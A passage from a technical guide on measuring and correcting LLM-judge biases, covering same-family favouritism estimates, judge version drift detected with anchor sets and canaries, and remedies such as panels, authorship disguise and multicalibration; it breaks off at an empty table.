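### When similarity and ability overlap

The main danger with a similarity coefficient is confusing favouritism with ability. Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so a strong judge usually has a higher CAPA with strong candidates than with weak ones. It may therefore give similar candidates high grades because it favours them, or just because they are better.

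With a single judge, we can't separate a candidate's ability from the effect of its similarity to the judge, because each candidate has only one similarity value. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the general point that a judge's verdicts alone can't determine how much credit it gives for a feature of the answer. A statistical correction then just reproduces the analyst's assumptions. Position bias is an exception, because the evaluator can swap the order of the answers and keep everything else the same. The equivalent for similarity is to have a different judge grade the same candidate.

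The model can estimate λ, the coefficient on similarity, precisely only if the similarity gap between candidates differs enough from judge to judge. For example, two strong judges might have CAPA values of 0.50 and 0.48 with a strong candidate, and 0.20 and 0.22 with a weak one. The gap is 0.30 for the first judge and 0.26 for the second. The ability terms absorb what the two gaps share, which leaves only the difference of 0.04 for estimating λ. If the same contrast in the grades has a standard error of 0.2 logits, the standard error of λ is 0.2/0.04 = 5. The correction to the first judge's grade gap between the candidates, 0.30λ, then has a standard error of 1.5 logits, which is too large for the correction to be useful.

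Replacing the second judge with one whose CAPA is 0.25 with the strong candidate and 0.45 with the weak one raises the contrast to 0.50 and lowers the standard error of the correction to 0.12 logits.

Before fitting the model, an evaluator can check how well judge and candidate averages alone predict the similarity values. If the averages explain 95% of the variation, the standard error of λ will be about 4.5 times as large as it would be if they explained none. Many programs stabilise their estimates with a penalty that pulls abilities towards zero, which makes the problem worse. λ can then include effects that are really due to ability, because one coefficient incurs a smaller penalty than many large abilities.

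The overlap disappears if every candidate has the same number of related judges, as in the crossed design of Awuni and colleagues. Their same-family coefficient was 0.270 with no other terms in the regression and 0.298 with terms for quality, style, length, judge and candidate.

Even with a varied panel, differences in discrimination can look like a similarity effect, just as they can look like family preference. In the earlier example, the judge with a discrimination of 1.5 separates the strong and weak candidates by 3 logits, and the judge with 0.5 separates them by 1. If the first judge has a CAPA of 0.5 with the strong candidate and 0.2 with the weak one, while the second has 0.3 with both, the estimate of λ is (3 − 1)/(0.3 − 0), or about 6.7, even though neither judge favours similar candidates.

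If λ falls to near zero after adding a discrimination value for each judge, the original estimate probably reflected discrimination. Eckes describes a simpler check, plotting a rater's interaction terms (as t values) against the candidates' ability. A clear upward slope would suggest that the judge separates candidates more sharply than the other judges do. For the rater in his example, the correlation was only 0.06.

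An evaluator can also add a known bias to the grades and check whether the Rasch model recovers it. İlhan (2019), in *An Empirical Study for the Statistical Adjustment of Rater Bias*, took this approach with human raters, adding bias to a dataset that had none and then testing statistical adjustments for it.

### A same-family estimate on MT-Bench

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, put a similar term into a model that combines pairwise verdicts with scores. For pairwise verdicts, the log-odds that candidate A beats candidate B are

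θ_A − θ_B + position bias + λ_Aj − λ_Bj,

where λ_Aj is judge j's favour towards candidate A. The scores follow a many-facet Rasch model. The researchers fitted both parts together to GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench, with an adjustment for length, and estimated a same-family effect of 0.411. If the scale is ordinary logits, GPT-4 would pick an OpenAI model over an equally good competitor 60% of the time.

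The researchers say the estimate confirms that GPT-4 favours its own family, but they give no confidence interval for it. They do give one for position bias, from −0.253 to +0.076 around an estimate of −0.165. As printed, this interval includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because an upper limit of −0.076 would make the interval symmetrical around the estimate.

A more serious concern is that the data may not determine the effect at all. The paper describes the grades as GPT-4's, but it also reports how much position bias varies between judges, without naming any others. If GPT-4 was the only judge, or if all the judges came from OpenAI, every OpenAI candidate got the same bonus in every comparison. Raising the bonus by 0.4 and lowering those candidates' abilities by 0.4 would then leave every prediction unchanged.

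The software would still produce a number, because the researchers used a ridge penalty, which favours solutions with small squared values. Suppose a fair judge grades two OpenAI candidates with real abilities of 1.0 and 0.5, and all other candidates have an ability of zero. Without a same-family effect, the squares add up to 1.25. With an effect of 0.5, the two abilities become 0.5 and 0, and the squares, including that of the effect, add up to only 0.50. If the penalty covers both abilities and the effect, the software will return the second solution, which shows favouritism that doesn't exist.

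The direction of the correction is also puzzling. If GPT-4 gives OpenAI models undeserved credit, removing that credit should lower their estimated abilities. Yet the paper states, without explaining why, that models affiliated with a provider get the largest *upward* corrections and that the others move down.

The adjustments for position and length could outweigh the same-family effect, since some models appeared in one position much more often than in the other. The combined model could also spread abilities further apart than the simple one does, which would raise strong models and lower weak ones, whatever their developer. A sign error is also possible. Refitting the model with the same-family effect set to zero and everything else unchanged would show what that effect does on its own.

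Katoch and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 models, and their method usually needed fewer comparisons than simple averaging to recover the true ranking. These results support the general approach, but they can't show how much GPT-4 favours OpenAI's models on MT-Bench, because researchers choose the biases in a simulation.

The figure of 0.411 is therefore not a sound basis for correcting scores. A convincing estimate would need judges from several developers to grade the same answers. Awuni and colleagues had such data for older open models, and the 95% interval for their same-family coefficient is roughly 0.23 to 0.37.

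## Detecting and correcting changes in a judge over time

An estimate of a judge's severity or favour holds only for the version of the judge that gave the grades. If the judge changes, a candidate's score can change even if its answers are just as good. Exam boards have the same problem with human raters, who may grade work of the same quality differently over time. Testing specialists call this *rater drift*.

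### How human markers drift

Human markers drift in several ways, and some are hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch methods on simulated grades. The methods could usually identify markers who shifted at least moderately towards the middle or the ends of the scale. They detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when those effects were very large.

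Human markers vary, but often not in the same direction. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that the accuracy of some markers of an American exam in English literature changed as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale. According to Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, only a small proportion of Myford and Wolfe's 101 markers drifted in severity, usually at a single check rather than in a trend. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no overall drift in England's national curriculum tests, but individual markers' severity varied a lot.

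Drift can be an improvement. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) compared markers' scores for a writing test with those of an expert panel. On the shorter task, new markers started 0.9 of a mark below the panel and became half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. However, they knew they could lose their jobs over the checks, so their ordinary marking may have differed.

When many people share the grading, one person's drift partly cancels another's. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* puts the cumulative effect of drift at less than one point, on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points. A benchmark with a single model as judge lacks this protection, because a change in the judge affects every grade.

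### Severity that depends on the date

The Rasch model can allow for drift by giving each judge a separate severity for each period:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α_jt − τ_k.

Here α_jt is the severity of judge j in period t. Suppose a candidate's ability is 0.7 logits above the difficulty of a pass/fail task. If the judge's severity rises from 0.2 in March to 0.7 in April, the candidate's chance of passing falls from 62% to 50%.

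Separate estimates are noisy when each period has few grades. A Bayesian version of the model therefore assumes that a judge's severity starts each period near its previous value:

α_jt ~ Normal(α_j,t−1, σ_j).

The spread σ_j describes how much the judge's severity tends to change from month to month. Suppose March's severity was 0.2, and the estimate from April's grades alone is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.3. If σ_j is 0.1, the model moves only a tenth of the way from 0.2 to 0.8 and estimates 0.26. If σ_j is 0.6, it estimates 0.68. This smoothing suits a person whose standards shift gradually. It would understate the change if a developer replaced the judge, so an evaluator should start a new sequence whenever the judge's version is known to have changed.

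The model also needs a link between periods, just as it needs one between judges that grade different candidates. One solution is to have the judge regrade some old outputs, called an *anchor set*. Since these outputs stay the same, a lasting change in their grades must come from the judge.

The choice of old outputs can create a false trend, though. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example with two grades, 1 and 2. In every row below, the second scoring gives each grade half the time, regardless of the first grade:

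| Old outputs first graded 1 and 2 | First average | Second average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 and 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 stricter |
| 80 and 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 more lenient |

High grades are partly luck, so outputs selected for their high grades tend to get lower ones when they are graded again. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the new grades with a second set of grades from the original occasion, separately for outputs that first got a 1 and those that first got a 2. They point out that the same problem arises when one automated scoring engine replaces another. With a model judge, the evaluator can have the old version grade every output twice, select the anchors by the first grade, and compare the new version's grades with the old version's second grades.

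Raters can also link new grades to the old scale. O'Neill (1999) explains in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* that common tasks aren't enough when people give the grades, because new raters' severity also has to be on the old scale. Exam boards therefore bring back some raters whose severity they already know. If one of them has become harsher or more lenient relative to the others, statisticians treat that person as a new rater and use only the rest as the link. But if two of four returning raters have changed relative to the other two, statisticians can't tell from the grades which pair changed, and the best guide is how stable each rater was in the past.

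An open model can serve as the stable rater in an automated evaluation. The evaluator can store the model's weights and run them with the same software and settings each time, so at least one judge stays the same when the commercial ones change.

### What changes in a model judge

Fatigue and experience don't affect a model judge, because its weights stay fixed while it grades. Changes in its grading come from outside the judge and usually happen all at once. If each call contains a single answer, the previous answer can't influence the grade. The dynamic model of Mignemi and colleagues has a term for that influence, which an evaluator might need if one prompt contains several candidates' answers.

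A judge can change when its developer releases new weights, sometimes under the same model name. The hosting company may also change its serving system, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or batching requests differently. The evaluator may edit the prompt, and even a rewording can change how judges rank in severity, as Sunkavalli found on English essays.

A model version can also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored the English ones. The first sign was that all 12 requests for it to score the *canaries* failed. These are 12 fixed essays that every judge was supposed to score at intervals with the temperature set to zero. Canaries are more useful for detecting silent changes, where the judge still answers but its scores shift.

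### Five version changes on the same essays

Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of five judges on the 977 Portuguese essays, which had human scores from 0 to 1,000. Negative offsets in the table mean that a judge scored below the human scores on average:

| Version change | Old offset | New offset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
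| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

The last column uses unrounded offsets. All five changes were larger than chance would explain, in a test with a 1% risk of even one false alarm. The changes had no common direction, and newer versions weren't consistently closer to the human scores. Claude Sonnet moved 45 points towards the human scores and then 133 points away. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) likewise concludes that a newer version may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces.

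Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, though Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so the study can't separate the effect of new weights from that of the serving system.

An evaluator can detect such a change by having both versions grade the same anchors. The standard error of the average change is s/√n, where n is the number of anchors and s is the standard deviation of the changes for individual essays. Sunkavalli reports values of s from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, which give these standard errors:

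| Anchors | If s is 47 | If s is 104 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 points | 23.3 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 10.4 points |

With 20 anchors, the average change has to exceed about 2.1 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If s, the standard deviation of the changes, is 47, the threshold is 22 points, and if s is 104, it is 49 points. Samples of 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change in Claude Opus was too small to detect as reliably. With 100 anchors, the threshold falls to between 9 and 21 points, and Sunkavalli's test detected the Opus change 99% of the time.

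An evaluator needs about 10.5 × (s/d)² anchors for a 90% chance of detecting a change of d points. If s is 75 and the smallest change that matters is 20 points, the evaluator needs about 148 anchors. Sunkavalli averaged three calls per essay for each version. Scores from single calls vary more, so they would require more anchors.

Watching the judge's agreement with human scores is less effective. With 20 essays, an alarm based on agreement caught the 133-point change in Claude Sonnet 77% of the time. The alarm also did not show the size or direction of the change, which the evaluator needs to correct the scores.

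### Correcting the scores with human-scored anchors

The simplest correction for a detected change is a *mean offset*. If the judge scores the anchors 60 points below the human scores on average, the evaluator adds 60 to all the judge's scores. A linear correction also rescales the judge's scores so that their spread matches that of the human scores.

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on 400 essays that weren't in the anchor set. Without a correction, the judges' typical error (the root mean square difference from the human scores) was 191 points. A mean offset reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A linear correction with 100 anchors reduced it to 154, but the difference from the mean offset with 100 anchors was within the margin of error. A more flexible method, which matched percentiles instead of averages, reduced it only to 178 because it fitted chance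 patterns in the anchors.

Most of the error remained because a correction for the average doesn't change the judge's opinion of any particular essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and an average offset of 189. These combine as squares, so removing the offset entirely would leave

√(243² − 189²) = 153 points.

That remainder is disagreement about individual essays, which more anchors won't remove. Some of it comes from mistakes in the human scores.

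The remaining error matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, applying a mean offset to Nova Lite's scores reduced wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. After the correction, 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

Averages over many essays are easier to correct. If an evaluator had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without a correction, a group of equally good essays would have appeared 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, and a single calibration would be within 13 points of the right answer 95% of the time. But the anchors have to match the task. Sunkavalli found that replacing separate marks for five skills with one overall mark substantially changed some judges' severity, even on the same essays.

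No single correction works if the new judge ranks the outputs differently. Suppose the old version gives two essays 600 and 560, while the new one gives them 500 and 540. Adding points to both, or stretching the scale, leaves the second essay ahead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* therefore recommends testing a new judge on anchors before it grades anything that matters, and choosing among three responses:

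- If only the overall level has moved, the evaluator can calibrate the new scores.
- If the ranking has changed, the evaluator should grade the old outputs again with the new judge.
- If the new judge no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use its scores.

A judge's rankings change slightly even when the same version grades the same outputs twice. The evaluator should therefore compare the correlation between the old and new versions' rankings with the correlation between rankings from two runs of the old version.

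### Telling severity drift from a change in favour

A judge can become stricter with every candidate, or it can start to favour different candidates. The Rasch model can describe both with one severity and one similarity coefficient per period:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_c − δ_i − α_jt − τ_k + λ_jt s_jct.

A rise in α_jt lowers every candidate's grades, while a rise in λ_jt raises candidates' grades in proportion to their similarity to the judge, s_jct. The evaluator should recalculate this similarity, measured by CAPA, for each version of the judge, because a new version may make different mistakes from the old one.

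Suppose an evaluator has anchors from three model families, A, B and C. Here is how their grades would move, in logits, after three different changes in the judge:

| What changed | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge became stricter with everyone | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The judge stopped favouring A | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The judge's favour moved from A to B | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

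If all the anchors came from family A, the three cases would look identical. The evaluator would conclude that the judge had become stricter and add 0.5 logits to every new grade. This correction would be right in the first case. In the second, it would make B and C appear to have improved by 0.5 logits since the last round, and in the third, it would make B appear to have improved by a full logit.

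The evaluator needs to test each of the three families separately, because the overall average can hide changes within them. In the third case that average is zero, so a monitor for severity would detect no change.

Two families aren't enough either, for the reason O'Neill gives about returning raters. If A's grades fall by 0.5 and B's stay the same, the judge may have stopped favouring A, or it may have become stricter by 0.5 and started favouring B by the same amount. The first explanation is more likely if the grades of several unrelated families also stay the same, though this would also happen if the judge had become stricter and started favouring all of them equally.

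The anchors from each family should also vary in quality, because a judge that starts to separate good and bad work more sharply can appear to have changed which family it favours. If A's anchors were all strong and B's all weak, such a change would widen the gap between their scores and look like a shift in favour towards A.

One workable design uses 300 anchors, with 20 weak, 20 average and 20 strong outputs from each of five sources: the judge's own model family, three other families and human writers. The evaluator should sort outputs into these three levels by human grades, because selecting on the old judge's scores creates false trends. The human graders shouldn't see the judge's grades, which could influence their own. Baird and colleagues report that exam supervisors disagreed less with a marker when they could see the original mark.

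Changes in favour are harder to detect than changes in severity. If s is 75 points, the standard error of the average change over all 300 anchors is 4.3 points. For the difference between two sources with 60 anchors each, it is

75 × √(2/60) = 13.7 points.

Even if the evaluator divides all the anchors into only two groups, the difference between the groups has twice the standard error of the overall average. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average would take four times as many anchors. Estimating the change in λ from all the sources together uses the data more efficiently, if the judge's favour follows the chosen measure of similarity.

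### When the candidates become more like the judge

Favouritism can also grow while the judge stays the same. Suppose λ is 2 and a developer trains its next model on data similar to the judge's, raising the model's CAPA with the judge from 0.2 to 0.4. The model would gain 0.4 logits of undeserved credit, so its pass rate on tasks it used to pass 50% of the time would rise to 60%, even though the model is no better.

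A fixed anchor set can't reveal this, because it contains only old outputs. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this property to tell whether a judge or the system it grades has changed. It regularly inserts an old output with a frozen human score among the new ones. If the judge changes, the grades of both old and new outputs can change. If only the system changes, the grades of the old outputs stay the same. But unchanged grades on old outputs can't show whether the system has improved or has only become more like the judge.

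To check whether a candidate's higher scores reflect better outputs, the evaluator needs human grades or another reference score for some of the new outputs. Suppose the judge scored the candidate's old outputs 10 points higher than human graders did, and scores its new outputs 40 points higher. If the judge's grades for the fixed anchors haven't changed, 30 points of the candidate's apparent improvement don't reflect better outputs. The human graders' standards may also have changed, so they should regrade some old outputs mixed in with the new ones, without knowing which are which.

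This problem may become more common, since Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. The evaluator should therefore measure each new candidate's similarity to the judge, even when the judge hasn't changed.

### A schedule for monitoring a judge

The following routine would suit a benchmark that runs for months or years:

1. Pin the judge to a dated version where the provider offers one, and record the prompt, the settings and the hosting service. Store every output and grade, because a withdrawn judge can't grade anything again. Keep the anchors private so that future judges are less likely to train on them.
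2. Run about a dozen canaries at a temperature of zero before and after each round of grading, and daily during long rounds. Some judges vary slightly even at zero, so compare any difference with the usual variation between repeated calls.
3. Regrade the full anchor set on a regular schedule and after any change in the canaries, the model version, the prompt or the hosting service. Before a planned switch, have both versions grade the anchors while the old one is still available.
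4. Test the overall level, each family and the ranking against the original baseline. A judge that drifts by five points a month might pass every comparison with the previous month. Repeated tests also produce false alarms, so use a stricter threshold or a method designed for continuous monitoring, as *Who Drifted* does.
5. If only the severity has moved, link the new scores to the old scale using the anchors, and check the result on outputs that played no part in the calibration. If the favour or the ranking has moved, grade all the stored outputs again with the new judge.
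6. Mark the change in the published results, with its date, the two versions and the size of the correction with its margin of error. Show both versions' scores for the outputs that both judges graded. If a reliable link is impossible, start a new series instead of joining the two.

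## Choosing judges and adjusting scores in an evaluation

A stable judge can still be unfair. An evaluator who finds similarity bias can choose different judges, change the information they receive or correct their grades afterwards. Some of these remedies are free, while others need thousands of human labels.

### Leaving out related judges

The easiest remedy is to ignore any grade that a judge gives its own output. Mahbub and Feng (2025) recommend this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* but didn't test it. This removes the self-preference in those grades but not family preference, so it is safer to exclude every judge from the candidate's family. Even then, judges may favour other developers' models that make the same mistakes as they do. Excluding judges can also mean losing some expertise, as it would have for the NIH, though there is little sign that model judges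 are especially good at evaluating related models.

Exclusion also means that different candidates have different judges. The K-Bench grades show how this can go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a candidate, and it was stricter than the other two judges. Here are the average grades for Sol and its closest rival under four rules:

| Grades used | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 8.04 | 7.61 |
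| Without Sol's grade for itself | 8.11 | 7.61 |
| The same, corrected for Sol's severity | 8.11 | 7.96 |
| Without Sol as a judge of either model | 8.11 | 8.22 |

Dropping only Sol's grade for itself widens its lead, because Sol is the strictest judge and its grade for Opus still counts. Correcting for strictness narrows the lead, but Sol stays ahead because it marked Opus down by more than its general strictness predicts. That low grade may be justified, but a judge can also help its own candidate by marking down a close rival. When two candidates have close scores, the evaluator should therefore compare them using only judges unrelated to both.

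### Changing the question

The grading format also affects self-preference. On the instruction-following test IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when open models compared two answers than when they graded one answer at a time. They suggest that a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer beside it. Checking all the criteria in one call also produced slightly less self-preference than checking them separately. However, separate calls weaken the halo effect, so the evaluator has to decide which problem matters more.

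If the evaluation needs pairwise verdicts, it helps to test possible judges first. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated scores within 0.25 points as equal. They counted how often each judge picked its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. The result ranged from 0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

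A model's ability to pick the better answer is a poor guide to how fairly it judges its own answers. In a second test, where one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other, thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, but only three of them had a self-preference within 0.08 of zero.

The baseline measures how often a judge picks a designated answer in both orders, and either answer in a pair can be the designated one. On average, it therefore equals half the share of pairs with a consistent verdict, whatever kind of answer the judge prefers. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change with the order but not for stylistic preferences, so a judge that writes long answers and prefers them will still seem to favour itself.

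Yang and colleagues then changed the prompt for four judges with high self-preference. Each judge had to pick a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

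Better prompts can also improve accuracy. *Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies using 400 human verdicts from MT-Bench. The best one combined a rubric with written reasoning and ran each comparison in both orders, declaring a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015.

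Some of that gain may come from calling more close pairs ties rather than from less bias, because these judges had almost no position bias to remove and a tie counted as correct whenever the human verdict was a tie. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to rule out chance.

### Disguising who wrote the answer

Hiding a candidate's name leaves its style visible, so Mahbub and Feng edited the text itself. In their experiment, models read a long passage, chose one of four options and gave a short reason. Llama 3.3 70B then replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms, and the judge compared the edited answer with another model's.

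The judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Picked the rival's correct answer over its own wrong one | After the word swap | Change in accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 points |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 points |
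| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 points |

Even after the swap, three of these judges chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. The changes ranged from a 2.8-point drop for DeepSeek-V3 to a 5.4-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B.

The edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and people who compared 500 edited answers with the originals found no difference in quality. This suggests that the edits did not simply make the judge's answers worse. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits work mainly by making it harder for judges to recognise their own text. The results for Mistral Small fit this conclusion less well. It recognised only 8.3% of its own answers before the edits and 7.1% afterwards, yet its accuracy on the pairs it should lose rose by almost 7 points.

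Having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, was a more thorough disguise, but it increased both self-recognition and harmful self-preference. With the differences in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. No disguise can prevent this without changing what the answer says.

Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's answer. A fair benchmark would have to edit every answer, which they haven't tested. Edits can also damage poems, quotations or code. When Mahbub and Feng edited code, they changed the programming style and discarded the 2% of programs whose output no longer matched the original. The two judges' accuracy rose or stayed the same against every rival, though some samples were very small.

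### Using a panel

A panel costs more because every judge has to grade every answer. Pombal and colleagues took the largest judge from each of five model families and used the majority verdict on each IFEval criterion. The panel was at least as accurate as each of its members and showed less self-preference, but some remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families.

A majority vote reduces favouritism without removing it. Suppose a candidate fails a criterion, and four unrelated judges each have an independent 20% chance of passing it by mistake, while the candidate's own judge has a 40% chance. That judge's vote matters only when the other four split evenly, which happens 15.4% of the time. The panel then wrongly passes the candidate 8.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% if all five judges had a 20% chance of error. The candidate's undeserved advantage falls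 from 20 percentage points with its own judge alone to about 3 with the panel, but it is still about 1.5 times as likely to pass as it would be with five fair judges.

Five judges are also worth less than five independent opinions if they make the same mistakes. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of

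(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The panel is therefore as precise as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. Suppose each of five judges has a typical error of 10 points, so that σ² is 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is (100/5) × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 60. Here are the results for other correlations:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Typical error | Equivalent independent judges |
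|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.5 points | 5.0 |
| 0.15 | 32 | 5.7 points | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 7.7 points | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 9.2 points | 1.2 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only two independent ones. Pombal and colleagues' five judges had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.15 on faulty code. If we treat that as the correlation between their errors, the panel was worth about three independent judges. The correlation may be higher for the strongest current models, since Hossain and colleagues found that three of them made the same mistakes far more often than independent judges would.

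The evaluator should calculate ρ from the judges' errors against a reference score, not from the correlation between their grades.

Adding a weak judge can make a panel worse. If one judge has a typical error of 5 points, another has a typical error of 15, and their errors are independent, the simple average of their scores has a typical error of 7.9 points.

The choice of judge families affects rankings, because a candidate from a family with no judge on the panel doesn't get any bonus that judges give to models from their own family. If five judges' scores count equally, a judge that gives models from its own family 10 extra points raises their averages by 2 points.

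Disagreements between judges can also show which criteria need rewriting. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was higher on criteria where judges disagreed more, and on criteria that deduct points for a fault. Dropping disputed criteria would reduce the bias, but it would also change what the benchmark measures and leave in any mistakes that all the judges share.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

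Some methods use a group of judges to correct each member, without any human labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, do this by adjusting Elo ratings. Normally, a candidate's rating changes after each comparison by

K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) uses a small neural network to choose a new K for each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value in between. The network sees embeddings of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It can therefore learn to discount a win by an answer that resembles the judge's own.

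The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings. Ten models acted as both judges and candidates. On 100 new prompts with human labels, the typical spread between judges' ratings fell from 194 to 71 points. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

But the simple average of the judges' ordinary ratings had a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who already has grades from all ten judges is therefore better off averaging them, which is easier and apparently more accurate. UDA makes more sense for someone who can run the full panel once to train the network and wants to use a single judge afterwards. All these correlations are rough because they come from only ten candidates. The 95% interval around 0.89 is about 0.59 to 0.97.

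Agreement between judges can rise while accuracy falls. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the spread fell further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrain the judges instead in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*. Their method, Genii, has several models answer the same question repeatedly and uses embeddings to measure how close each answer is to the other models' answers. It then trains every model to be more likely to write the answer closest to the group and less likely to write the one furthest from it. The researchers expect models that give better answers to judge better too.

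They tried this with three small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy as a judge rose from 63.2% to 66.7%, and harmful self-preference fell from 65.5% to 50.6%. But Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate on two of five benchmarks, and in a separate group of Qwen models, the 14B model's harmful self-preference on one set of questions rose from 21.4% to 31.1%. The method took 13.3 GPU hours for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.3 for using the model as it was.

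The fall in self-preference is also hard to interpret because the test used answers that the models had written before training. A retrained judge may favour its old answers less but still favour its new ones. Training models to answer alike may also make their errors more similar, which would make them less useful together on a panel.

Neither method can remove a bias that all the judges share, because the consensus contains it. If most judges share the bias, a judge that doesn't can become less accurate. For example, if nine judges overrate a candidate by 40 points and the tenth rates it correctly, the average is 36 points too high. Pulling the tenth judge all the way to the average would give it an error of 36 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

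Genii has the same problem, because it defines a good answer as one that resembles the group's answers. If most of the models give the same false date, training will favour answers that contain it.

### Correcting grades with human labels

Human labels can expose a shared bias. The simplest ways to use them are to calibrate the overall score level on human-scored anchors, or to fit a similarity term to the grades, check it against the labels, and subtract it. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a more ambitious method for pairwise verdicts.

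CaLLM starts with the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better. A judge is *calibrated* if people agree with it 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Multicalibration* requires this to hold within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where only one answer comes from the judge's family. The bias for a group is

the largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average(Y − f)|.

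Here f is the judge's confidence in the first answer, and Y is 1 if people preferred that answer and 0 if they didn't.

Suppose a judge is 80% confident in each of 1,000 verdicts. In 200 of them it chose a related model's answer over an unrelated model's, and people agreed 60% of the time. In the other 800, people agreed 80% of the time. Overall, people agreed with 76% of the verdicts, so ordinary calibration would change every 80% to 76%. Multicalibration would lower the confidence to 60% for the 200 and leave the other 800 at 80%. The correction can also reverse a verdict. If the judge gave the related model's answer a 55% chance of winning, but people preferred it in only 40% of such pairs, the other answer would win after correction.

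The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence.
2. The software compresses the difference between the two answers' embeddings into 4 to 32 values.
3. A program called MCGrad uses those values, the judge's confidence and the human labels to find groups where the confidence is wrong, and learns a correction.
4. The evaluator applies the correction to new pairs. This requires no further calls to the judge.

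The evaluator can also give MCGrad labels showing which answers come from the judge's family. This made little difference to the family error, because the software could already identify the family groups from the embeddings with about 98% accuracy.

The main experiments used Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge and counted Llama models as its relatives. The family error in the table is a percentage based on the largest accumulated gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices in any family group:

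| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Family error before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
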